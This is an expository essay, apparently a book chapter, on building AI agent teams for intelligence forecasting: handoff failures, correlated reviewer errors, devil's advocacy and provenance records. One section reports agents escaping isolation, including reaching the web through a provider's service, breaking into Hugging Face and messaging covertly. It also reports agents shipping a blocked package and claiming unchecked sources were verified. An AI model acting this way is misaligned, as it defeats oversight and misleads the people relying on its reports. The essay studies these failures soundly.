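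Dimyanoglu then gave the team a question about Taiwan. The sub-questions overlapped, and the instruction meant to keep the collector blind revealed what it was supposed to hide. The final report named actors and targets that appeared nowhere in the collected material, and he answered the question in his title with "Apparently Not".

The invented actors and targets are the most serious of these faults because a customer who read only the report could not have noticed them. Incoming material was handled with great care, but the reporter came last, and none of the six roles included comparing the report with what the collector had found.

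The failed blinding is an easy mistake to make, because telling a gatherer not to look for signs of a strike reveals that somebody is thinking about one. The analyst agents, which knew the scenarios, could also have revealed one by sending a request back to collection for evidence about it.

The test shows faults that can occur even when every agent has a sensible job description. It involved only one question, one small model and one author, so it cannot show how often such teams fail. A larger model might well have written sub-questions that did not overlap.

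### Roles in prompts and roles in software

The rules that failed in Dimyanoglu's test appear to have been instructions to a model. Such instructions create a prompted role, which exists only in the text that tells the agent what to do. The model will usually comply, but nothing stops it when it does not. In an enforced role, the surrounding software controls which text reaches the agent, which tools it can use and which of its outputs go forward. For example, an agent that is only told not to edit a draft can still edit it, but an agent without write access cannot, even if the model misunderstands its job.

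Software checks could have caught all of Dimyanoglu's faults, though not every fault like them. A program could compare the meanings of each pair of sub-questions and send the list back if any two overlapped too much. It could also compare the documents each sub-question retrieved, since two sub-questions that return the same ten documents are probably one question. Overlap matters because a team may count the same risk twice. If the border team had listed technical faults under two names, at 6% each, and treated them as independent, its estimate would have risen from 20% to 24%. Checking for overlap would not have found the missing labour branch, however.

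The software could keep a gatherer blind to the team's favoured answer by assembling the gatherer's instructions from a form. The planner would fill in the source, search terms and dates, with no space for free text, and a filter could reject any form that contained the favoured answer. A gatherer asked to search for "customs union strike ballot" could still guess what the team is considering, but the form would hide which answer the team prefers, which is the information most likely to bias the search.

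The invented names would have been the easiest fault to catch. Since the collector was supposed to return its material word for word, a program could have searched the collected text for every name in the report and held the report back if any was missing. The program would have to handle aliases and variant spellings, and it would wrongly flag some names that came from common knowledge. It would also miss an invented connection between two real names from the material. Checking whether a source supports a whole claim requires fuller records.

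Some experimental evidence suggests that prompted roles can make little difference. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested systems that automatically design teams of agents. In one of these systems, agents with expert roles suited to the task reached 53.4% accuracy, compared with 54.4% when every agent was a plain "assistant". The agents in this system also agreed immediately and unanimously in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and more than 90% with GPT-5.

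The researchers then designed a team by hand for an invented financial task. Each problem had a month of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' trades, and the team had to find which investor could reach a given profit or loss first or last. One agent turned the problem into a fixed form, another extracted the relevant prices and dates, and a third did the calculations using only those extracts. Ordinary Python code passed the work between them and made the final comparison. With GPT-5, this team got 96.5% of the problems right, compared with 57.0% at similar cost for a single agent that answered five times and took a majority vote. A weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, improved from 26.1% to 36.1%, and GPT-4o did not improve because it kept making mistakes in retrieval and arithmetic.

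Enforcement accounts for only part of that jump. The researchers knew the structure of the task in advance, and they gave the final comparison to code, which sorts dates without error. The structure of a ministry's question isn't known in advance. The experiment is better evidence for using code wherever code can do the job than for dividing work among agents in general.

Enforced limits can fail too. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) gave each agent an isolated software environment with its own files, credentials and tools. Some agents with unachievable goals looked for ways around the limits. For example, some whose web access was restricted reached the web through a model provider's service. Isolation has also failed outside this kind of research. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face,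 a platform for sharing AI models, and the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. A ministry that relies on a blind gatherer should therefore record what the gatherer actually received.

Letting an agent object also achieves little if its objections can't stop anything. In one scenario run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a security agent marked a malicious software package "BLOCK" and the release agent shipped it anyway. The mark was only a message and did not prevent the release. An adversarial reviewer that can only comment on a draft can be ignored in the same way, unless the software keeps the draft from being signed until the lead has answered each objection.

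### What goes wrong at handoffs

Every separation creates a handoff, a point where one agent's output becomes another's input. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard classification of failures in teams of agents, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The researchers developed it by closely reading 150 traces, step-by-step records of agents at work, and then used a language model to label 1,642 traces from seven systems. MAST sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups. Faults in the system's design, such as poor role specifications, made up 44.2% of failures. Misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring what another had told it, made up 32.3%, and failures to check the work properly made up 23.5%.

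The large share of design faults is mildly encouraging, because designers can fix them. When the researchers improved the role specifications in ChatDev, a system whose agents act as the staff of a software company, its success rate rose by 9.4%. So prompted roles can affect performance, though the gain is modest. The shares of faults come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 and may have changed since.

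Newer models still fail in many of the same ways. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, using models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and identified 20 kinds of failure. Their agents worked for different people or organisations, sometimes with opposing interests, so not all of the results apply to a team with one lead. The closest match to such a team is a set of legal tasks in which a lead agent had to assemble a document with help from specialist agents that held some of the files.

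Lead agents in these runs often submitted their work before the others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. They also reported documents as "not provided" when another agent had them and nobody had asked for them. In one antitrust case, these included an expert's report. In an intelligence assessment, this error could be worse than an obvious gap. If the border team had written in its draft that it found no reporting on labour disputes, the minister might have taken this as a sign that a strike was unlikely, when no agent had looked.

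Instructions also changed as agents passed them on. A price ceiling or approval requirement set by a person could narrow, broaden or disappear before it reached the agent that acted. In an analytic team, a question about closure "within 30 days" could similarly reach the gatherer without the time limit.

Most importantly, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent accepted the website text another agent quoted and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four. The border team made much the same mistake with its press reports. Checks happened only where the software forced them, for example by comparing two sets of results and stopping if they differed.

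The researchers relied largely on automated labelling and had people validate only the most important labels, so they may have missed some failures or an occasional check. They make no claim about how common each failure is. Even so, a lead would be unwise to assume that agents will check each other without being required to.

Forecasting teams have shown the same weakness. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. In another case, agents criticised each other's forecasts, and pressure to agree suppressed a minority view that was correct. More contact between agents is therefore not a simple fix for poor handoffs.

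Software can force an agent to consult another, but it cannot make the agent use the criticism it receives. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to failed runs in which agents could consult a stronger model. On software tasks, when the system rather than the agent decided to consult the stronger model, many of the failures involved an agent ignoring the input it received. This happened much less on the study's other benchmark.

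### Guessing to fill a gap

A handoff is more dangerous when the first agent tends to guess instead of reporting that it found nothing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this tendency with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 50%.

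The rate varied widely among leading models in late 2026. In November it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If an evidence gatherer could not find the facts behind ten of the border report's 60 claims and these rates applied, the model with the highest rate would make up facts for about six of the ten, and the one with the lowest would usually make up none. The rates probably would not apply exactly, since a gatherer can search and has instructions to cite what it finds.

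A low hallucination rate is not enough to make a good gatherer, because a model that knows very little can get one by declining nearly every question it cannot answer. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the firm's results, 1%. The most accurate model at the time, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, was 43. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 24% wrong and declined only 9%, which would make its hallucination rate more than 70%. A team that chooses its gatherer by accuracy alone may therefore get a model that seldom declines when it does not know the answer.

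Role separation can make a gatherer's guess more harmful, because the drafting model receives a neat answer with no record of the failed searches behind it. The remedy is to add a "not found" field and a list of the places searched to the handoff, and to have the software reject any answer without a source passage. The gatherer could still misread a passage, but it could no longer pass on a guess without one.

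### The case against separation

Critics of role separation can argue that one capable agent with all the evidence in front of it should do better than several that each see a part. Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) supports this with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let *A* be the right answer, *E* the full evidence and *M* the message in which one agent summarises the evidence for another. If *M* is produced from *E* alone, then

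*I(A; M) ≤ I(A; E)*

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The summary can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. In their experiments on questions that take several linked steps, a single agent matched or beat teams when both had the same budget for reasoning.

The inequality assumes an agent that makes perfect use of everything it reads. Tran and Kiela accept that teams can become competitive when a single agent uses its material poorly, or when the team uses more computation. The argument therefore does not count against blinding. A perfect reasoner would never gain from knowing less, but a real agent that knows the favoured answer may search for the wrong things.

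Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured the loss directly. They gave one model all the facts in a puzzle, then gave two copies of the same model half the facts each and let them talk. The tax is the difference between the two scores:

*tax = score alone with all the facts − score as a pair with half each*

Across 32 tasks and 11 models, the weakest models succeeded about half as often in pairs as alone, and stronger models lost less. Pairs that failed tended to make claims neither model had evidence for, fail to question each other or combine the two halves, and accept an answer without recomputing it. Instructions aimed at all four habits recovered about 38% of the loss. Without the instruction to recompute, they recovered about 10%, which could have been chance. The tasks were puzzles with exact answers, but the result gives some reason to have whoever receives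 a handoff redo part of the work.

The largest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the effect of using a team depends on the task. It tested 260 configurations with the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis that divides into separate parts, and up to 70.0% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. On web browsing, the gain was 9.2%. Errors multiplied 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked independently and 4.4-fold in teams where a central coordinator checked the results. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent got more than about 45% of a task right, which is a low threshold for current models.

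Other comparisons also show no advantage for teams. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. Both scored 0.739, even when the team had two to three times as much computing power. *PACE* (2026) cites research in which agents working towards consensus used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as one model correcting itself, but were no more accurate.

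Dividing an assessment among agents will therefore probably not give a ministry better forecasts. Accountability is the better reason to divide it, though these experiments did not measure whether a person could find the source of an error afterwards. Even this reason is limited, because a single agent that wrote down its sub-questions, saved its evidence and then drafted would leave much the same trail as three agents with separate tasks. But a single agent could not search without knowing an answer it had already formed, or be trusted to clear its own draft.

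That suggests separating agents only where it helps for an agent to lack information or access. The agent gathering evidence should not see the favoured answer, and the reviewer should not be able to edit the draft. There is no such reason to withhold evidence from the drafting agent, which should get the original documents rather than another agent's summary. In the border case, the drafting agent would then have had the full text of all three press reports, and a simple comparison could have shown that two of them used the same words.

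## When an AI reviewer is an independent critic

A reviewer that cannot edit the draft has to notice a fault and report it to get it fixed. The border team's adversarial reviewer criticised the wording and missed both the absent labour branch and the duplicated press report. Whether a different reviewer would have done better depends largely on how independent it was of the agents whose work it read.

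A critic is independent to the extent that it has information the author did not use, is free to disagree, and makes different errors from the author. A critic can have one of these without the others. An outside expert on customs unions might know things the team does not, but hold back criticism because the team lead decides who gets the next contract. A second copy of the drafting model does not have that incentive, but if it reads the same evidence folder, it will probably miss much of what the first copy missed.

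### The official devil's advocate

William Colby had run the CIA for about a month when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. Three weeks later he wrote to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that the analytical process needed an "automatic challenge" to the consensus. In January 1974 an officer on his staff played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts from across the agencies. General Daniel Graham, who oversaw the experiment, wanted to make the role permanent. For estimates that had passed unanimously year after year, he suggested printing a dissent in an annex and labelling it as artificial.

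The staff then interviewed current and former managers, and most disliked the idea. Some objected that there was no time for it. Others thought the role would push people into ever more extreme positions, partly because everyone would know they were acting. One official asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no grounds to accept. George Carver, who headed the officers in charge of joint estimates, wrote a memo called "Devilish Advocacy". He granted that majorities are sometimes wrong but thought it rash to assume that they always are. In their report, finished in November 1974, the staff noted that the options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to change anything.

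Richard Shryock, who had led the reviews of past failures, wanted a challenger who did not share the analysts' preconceptions, was not burdened by their colleagues' consensus and did not read every piece of current intelligence. The challenger's value would come more from a different perspective than from greater knowledge.

In February 1975 Graham's successor sent Colby a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or dangerous if wrong. No record shows that Colby decided on it. The idea returned as a review panel in 1977 and a proposed trial in 1982. The CIA set up a dedicated challenge unit only after another failure. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the agency's director ordered the creation of the Red Cell, a small group that wrote memos meant to provoke thought, not to serve as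 authoritative assessments.

The managers who resisted in 1974 complained that staged dissent is artificial. They had an interest in not being challenged, so their testimony is not neutral, but later experiments supported their complaint.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

In two 2001 papers, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* and *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with the majority to groups in which one member argued the same case as an assigned role. Sincere dissent led people to think more originally and find more and better solutions, while role-play tended to make them produce new arguments for what they already believed. Sincere dissent still did better when the researchers varied what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion.

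The researchers studied laboratory groups and measured thoughts and solutions, not the accuracy of forecasts. Still, the results fit RAND's finding that devil's advocacy sometimes leaves people more confident in their first view. A sincere dissenter, unlike an appointed one, risks being unpopular, and that risk suggests to everyone else that the objection may have merit.

An AI agent told to attack a draft looks much more like an appointed critic. The lead knows it was instructed to object, and it has no standing in the group to lose. Unlike a human critic, it does not soften criticism to protect a friendship, and the drafting agent does not take offence. But because it must find fault, it is not free to agree with the draft, so its objections are less informative.

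Suppose 30% of drafts contain a serious fault, and the reviewer raises a serious objection to 90% of those drafts but also to 80% of the sound ones. An objection then raises the chance that a draft is faulty only from 30% to about 33%. If the reviewer objected to just 10% of sound drafts, an objection would raise it to 79%. A ministry can measure both rates by giving the reviewer a mix of drafts with planted faults and drafts the ministry has already checked. Without those rates, a lead probably can't judge how much weight to give an objection.

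The ministry could also get something closer to sincere dissent by giving a second agent the minister's question, without the draft or any instruction to disagree, and having it write its own list of ways the crossing might close. If labour disputes appear on only one list, the difference comes from how the agents handled the question, not from an order to object. The lead needs disagreement that depends on the case, whether or not a language model can be sincere in the way a person can.

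### The arithmetic of shared error

Even a reviewer that is free to say anything adds little if it overlooks the same faults as the author. Suppose the drafting agent, checking its own work, misses 20% of faults, and so does the reviewer. If their misses are independent, both miss a fault 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their misses are correlated, the rate is higher:

*P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)*

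where *p* is the miss rate of each checker and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With *p* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.6, this gives 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6%, more than three times as many faults.

The faults that matter at review are the ones the author missed. An independent reviewer would miss 20% of those, but the correlated one misses 0.136 ÷ 0.2 = 68%. A reviewer that catches 80% of faults when tested on its own would therefore catch only 32% of the faults the author missed.

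A less accurate reviewer can therefore be the better choice. A reviewer that misses 40% of faults, independently of the author, leaves 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% undetected, while the reviewer that misses 20% but has a correlation of 0.6 with the author leaves 13.6%. A team that picks its reviewer from the top of a leaderboard is optimising for miss rate and ignoring correlation.

### How far language models share their errors

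The correlation of 0.6 is at the high end of what researchers have measured, but it is not far-fetched. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority of 100 human annotators set the right answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. Applied to checkers who each miss 20% of faults, those figures would give:

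| Correlation between misses | Faults both miss | Reviewer's miss rate on faults the author missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.0% | 20% |
| 0.161 (least correlated pair) | 6.6% | 33% |
| 0.391 (average pair) | 10.3% | 51% |
| 0.603 (most correlated pair) | 13.6% | 68% |
| 1 (identical) | 20.0% | 100% |

Adding reviewers helps less than one would hope when their judgments are correlated. Kohli uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that *k* correlated judges are worth: *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*), where *ρ* is the average correlation between judges. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise that figure above about 2.6.

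The panel of nine models got 72.0% of the items right, and its best single member got 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have got about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on one item in eleven, whereas nine independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Kohli tested whether the shortfall arose because some items were hard for all the models, and found that difficulty explained only a small part of it.

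The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old. People often disagree about such sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" are arguable readings. The human annotators were also far from fully independent, but they did much better than the models, with 5.8 effective votes on the same measure.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that buying the AI reviewer from a different company would reduce shared errors only modestly. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Coming from the same company raised that agreement by only about two percentage points, and by about seven in a larger set of 349 models. Accuracy had a larger effect in the first set, where more accurate pairs of models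 were more likely to agree when both were wrong. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

Better models may not solve this problem. They make fewer errors, but if the trend continues, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones the reviewer also makes.

A majority vote can reject a correct answer that only a minority of models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, an October 2026 benchmark of legal questions, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of the 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

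A reviewer with different information from the drafter may avoid the problem more easily than one from a different developer. *JuryProbe* (2026) deals with panels of models that judge factual claims without looking anything up, and so may all accept the same false claim. Where this risk is high, it has the panel's "accept" verdicts checked against evidence. In the border case, a reviewer built on the same model as the drafter could have found the duplicated news item if it had opened the press reports, because comparing two texts does not require a different perspective.

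Such checks take time, so a team has to choose where to make them. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) distinguishes how independent a check is on average from whether it helps when it could change the outcome. An extra vote might change a five-to-four verdict but not an eight-to-one verdict. The equivalent for an analytic team is to check the claims that would change its estimate if they were false, which excludes most of the 60 claims in the border report.

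### Familiar text and majority opinion

Models also tend to favour text like their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models could often tell their own summaries from those written by people or other models, and that the better a model was at this, the more it preferred its own.

Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model's answers to grade others. The judge overrated weaker models because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, and it inflated scores especially for models from its own company. It also underrated models more accurate than itself because it could not recognise correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A weaker model reviewing a stronger model's draft might therefore object most confidently where the draft is correct and the reviewer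 is wrong.

Groups of agents add pressure to conform. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Weng, Chen and Wang found that models changed their answers to reasoning questions to match wrong answers from other agents, and that prompting them to reflect reduced the effect. The instant unanimity that Jwalapuram and colleagues saw in their automatically designed teams may partly come from the same pressure, though agents running on one model would often agree even without influencing each other. The reviewer should write down its own view before it sees anyone else's verdict, which takes little effort.

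### What structured challenge achieves

If agents share their errors, a better procedure for weighing their answers might still lead to the right one. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AgentCDM* using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Several agents answered a multiple-choice question separately. A decision agent then applied ACH, treating the possible answers as hypotheses and the agents' arguments as part of the evidence. Before settling on an answer, it had to look for ways that answer could be wrong.

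The researchers compared this with several kinds of voting and with a decision agent that had no set method. They used three benchmarks, two of broad academic knowledge (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro) and one of school science (ARC-Challenge). Average accuracy across five underlying models was:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 65.9% |
| Voting, six methods | 65.8–66.0% |
| Decision agent without a set method | 66.0% |
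| Decision agent following ACH instructions | 67.9% |
| Decision agent trained on the ACH procedure | 77.5% |

Voting produced no gain, as one would expect when the voters are copies of one model. The ACH instructions alone raised scores by two points, but not for the strongest model, GPT-4, which lost 4.8 points on MMLU-Pro when it followed them. Even with the trained decision agent, GPT-4 gained only between 0.9 and 2.1 points on the three benchmarks.

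ACH probably accounts for only part of the jump to 77.5%. The training rewarded right answers as well as adherence to the procedure, so the agent may simply have become better at this kind of question. A model of the same size with general reasoning training reached 74.5% using the ACH instructions but none of the special training. An agent trained only on the strict stage of ACH did worse on all three benchmarks than one with a plain prompt. The full benefit appeared after a second stage, in which the researchers gradually relaxed the procedure.

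The test also skips the hardest part of ACH, which is coming up with hypotheses such as the dockers' go-slow. As in the experiment by Mandel and colleagues, the question came with the full list of possible answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality and variety of the hypotheses.

In debate, the other popular form of structured challenge, agents read each other's answers, criticise them and revise their own over several rounds. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li separated the effect of the discussion from the effect of having several agents vote. On seven benchmarks, voting alone accounted for most of the gain usually credited to debate.

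They explain this with a model of debate in which an agent's confidence in the right answer is, on average, the same after a round as before it. If the agents start with 60% confidence, some debates will raise it to 80% and others will lower it to 40%, but the average stays at 60%. Persuasion moves agents away from the right answer as much as towards it unless something favours the truth, and the researchers got better results when they biased the agents' revisions towards correct answers. In an analytic team, a source that the agents can open might have a similar effect, but more rounds of argument over the same three press reports would not.

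AgentCDM and debate give a ministry little reason to expect that a procedure will make up for missing information. They may still be worth using because they record the reasoning, since a completed matrix shows which evidence determined the conclusion.

### Judgement without an answer key

A reviewer of an intelligence assessment often has to make judgments that lack the clear right answer of a multiple-choice question, such as whether an argument is good enough or which of two gaps is more serious. *TASTE*, a benchmark published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, tests a similar kind of judgment. Models compared 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and had to say which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. *TASTE* estimates that another experienced researcher would agree 77%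 of the time.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60%, so the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. The other models' results were not distinguishable from chance. Some of those models, such as Claude Opus 5, were released after Fable 5, so newer models have not necessarily done better, at least on this task.

Two of the weaknesses that Baig and colleagues found would matter in a reviewer. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though their instructions warned against it. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A reviewer with this second weakness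 might approve the border draft because it answers every sub-question neatly, without considering whether they were the right sub-questions.

The human figure applies only to pairs that the authors selected because one researcher had a strong, confident preference. Before any discussion or selection, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Discussion raised agreement only among those who felt strongly. Experienced human reviewers are therefore much better than these models at judging clear cases, but perhaps not close ones.

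A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* also objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the best model did little written reasoning and could not search the web. This is a reasonable objection to the benchmark as a measure of ability, but ten minutes is more than a reviewer at the border ministry could expect to have.

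Models do much better where results can correct them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts fixed research problems and let them design one experiment after another. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing power. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than a leading scholar has published but mostly fail to pick better questions.

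If this pattern carries over to intelligence analysis, an AI reviewer should be more useful for finding flaws in how a team answered its questions than for noticing that it asked the wrong ones. In the border forecast, the sums were correct, but the team needed someone to ask about strikes.

### When the reviewer finds nothing

How much a clean review should raise the lead's confidence depends on how often the reviewer and the drafting agent miss the same faults. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance that the draft contains a serious fault the drafting agent missed. If an independent reviewer misses 20% of faults and raises no false alarms, a clean review lowers that chance to about 8%. If the reviewer's misses instead correlate with the drafter's at 0.6, it overlooks 68% of the faults the drafter missed, and a clean review lowers the chance only to about 23%. The file would show "no objections"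 in both cases.

If someone finds the fault later, the AI reviewer cannot be held accountable for missing it. A human reviewer could at least explain what they had checked, and would have had a reason to check it properly. When the reviewer is an AI, the lead is accountable for relying on the clean result, and whoever chose the reviewer is accountable for knowing how often it misses that kind of fault in that drafter's work. If nobody has measured this, the lead cannot fairly treat a clean result as much evidence that the draft is sound.

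A review that raises no objections should therefore list what the reviewer examined. The lead would have known where a person still had to look if the reviewer had written, "No objections; compared the three press reports with the claims that cite them; did not assess whether the sub-questions were complete."

Where the reviewer does object, the team should keep each objection together with what happened to it. Suppose a better reviewer had read the border draft and the record looked like this:

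| Objection | Outcome | Reason recorded by the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three press reports share a text | Accepted | Draft now counts two sources |
| "Very unlikely" understates a 20% chance | Answered | Draft also gives the figure |
| No sub-question covers strikes | Overruled | No union has announced a dispute |

After the strike on day 12, the minister could ask why the lead took the lack of an announcement as a sign that there would be no strike. The question is about a specific decision, and the lead can answer it, well or badly. A pass mark would look the same whether the reviewer had never thought of strikes, the team had investigated and found nothing, or the lead had dismissed the objection. The first case might call for a new reviewer, the second for no change, and the third for a conversation with the lead.

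The record also preserves minority views that a vote would discard. The Colombian result suggests that the correct answer may come from only one agent.

Keeping such a record has drawbacks. A reviewer that raises 20 points on every draft will nearly always have raised the one that turns out to matter, and the lead who overruled it will look careless in hindsight. Leads who know this may start writing their reasons to satisfy a future inquiry, or accept weak criticisms because that is safer than rejecting them. A later section covers how people respond to persuasive but mistaken criticism from a machine.

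The ministry can limit the damage by having the reviewer rank its objections and submit only the few that would change the estimate, and by judging each reason for overruling an objection by what the lead knew at the time. The record becomes fairer over many papers. If leads overruled 50 unrelated objections because they gave the event each one raised less than a 10% chance, no more than about five of those events should have happened. If 15 did, the leads are dismissing criticism too easily. If none did and the reviewer keeps raising similar points, the reviewer probably needs changing.

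## Tracing a claim back to its evidence

If someone objects that two press reports share a text, the team lead can check this in a minute or two, provided that the team kept both reports and noted where each came from. Such notes are part of a claim's provenance, the record of its sources, the steps that changed it, and who or what took those steps. Most readers of a finished report look for provenance in the citations, which guarantee less than they seem to.

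### Three questions behind a citation

Suppose the border draft contains the sentence "Officials have promised to keep the crossing open", with a link to a press report. A reader will probably assume that the evidence gatherer found the report, that the report supports the sentence, and that it helped produce the 20% forecast, but each of these can be true without the others.

The gatherer's search log shows whether it retrieved the report. If the cited address is not in the log, the drafting model may have invented it.

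Somebody has to read the report to find out whether it supports the sentence. If a mayor only hoped that the crossing would stay open, no official has promised anything, and even a perfect log would not show the difference.

The team will find it harder to establish whether the report influenced the forecast, because neither the log nor the report shows this. To find out, the team has to remove the report from the evidence folder, run the drafting model again and compare the results. Models give somewhat different answers each time, so the team needs several runs with the report and several without it.

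Duplicates can hide an item's influence. Suppose the model's estimates of the chance of a political dispute average 7% with all three reports, and still average 7% when the team removes either copy of the agency item alone. If the average rises to 12% when the team removes both copies, the item did influence the estimates, but one copy was enough to produce the full effect.

A source can also influence a forecast without supporting it. For example, a web page might contain hidden text instructing AI agents to play down the risk of closure. Or a report might support a claim without having influenced it, because a drafting model wrote the claim first and then attached a report that happened to agree. The lead needs to know what supports a claim in case the minister asks why anyone should believe it, and what influenced the claim in case the minister asks how the team came to be wrong.

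### The W3C model of provenance

*PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), sets out a general vocabulary for recording provenance. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a press report or a draft. An activity, such as searching or writing a draft, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or running software. The human lead and the AI agents are therefore all "agents" in *PROV-DM*.

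These are the relations that the border case needs:

- *used*: an activity made use of an entity.
- *wasGeneratedBy*: an activity produced an entity.
- *wasDerivedFrom*: one entity came from another, for instance by copying or revision.
- *wasAssociatedWith*: an agent had a role in an activity.
- *actedOnBehalfOf*: one agent carried out work for another, which keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

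Suppose that newspapers A and B copied the agency item, while C's reporter interviewed an official. With arrows running from origin to use, the graph looks like this:

```
news agency item ─┬─> report A ─┐
                  └─> report B ─┼─> "Officials have promised..." ─> 20% forecast
own interview ──────> report C ─┘
```

In a simplified form of W3C's notation, the record behind it would include these lines:

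```
wasDerivedFrom(report A, agency item)
wasDerivedFrom(report B, agency item)
wasDerivedFrom(report C, interview)
used(drafting, report A)
used(drafting, report B)
used(drafting, report C)
wasGeneratedBy(draft, drafting)
wasAssociatedWith(drafting, drafting model)
actedOnBehalfOf(drafting model, human lead)
actedOnBehalfOf(human lead, ministry)
```

The lead counts independent sources by following each line in the graph back to its start and counting the different starting points. The three reports have two such starting points. If the agency and C's reporter had both quoted the same spokesman, all three reports would rest on one person's word, and a graph that went further back would show that.

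The graph does not prove that the claim derives from everything the drafting model opened. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. W3C leaves others to decide when one thing derives from another, so somebody still has to establish each *wasDerivedFrom* line.

The *actedOnBehalfOf* lines show whom the minister could ask about the drafting model's work, but not how much responsibility each party bears. In W3C's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university, and all four are responsible in some way. This sense of responsibility is much looser than accountability because it can apply to software.

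The vocabulary also covers plans, meaning the steps an agent intended to follow. A team could record the decomposer's instructions and their version as a plan, and its list of sub-questions as an entity. The graph above cannot show the missing labour branch because the draft contains no claim about strikes to trace back. Recording the list would help, but an investigator would have to open it and notice that the labour branch was missing.

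### Sourcing rules for intelligence analysts

US intelligence analysts already work under detailed rules on sources. The Intelligence Community's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015), known as ICD 206, requires a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific judgement depends on one. The endnote must identify the originator and date and let a reader find the source. It should refer to the most original source that has the information in usable form. Under this rule, the border draft would have cited the agency item once rather than two newspapers that copied it.

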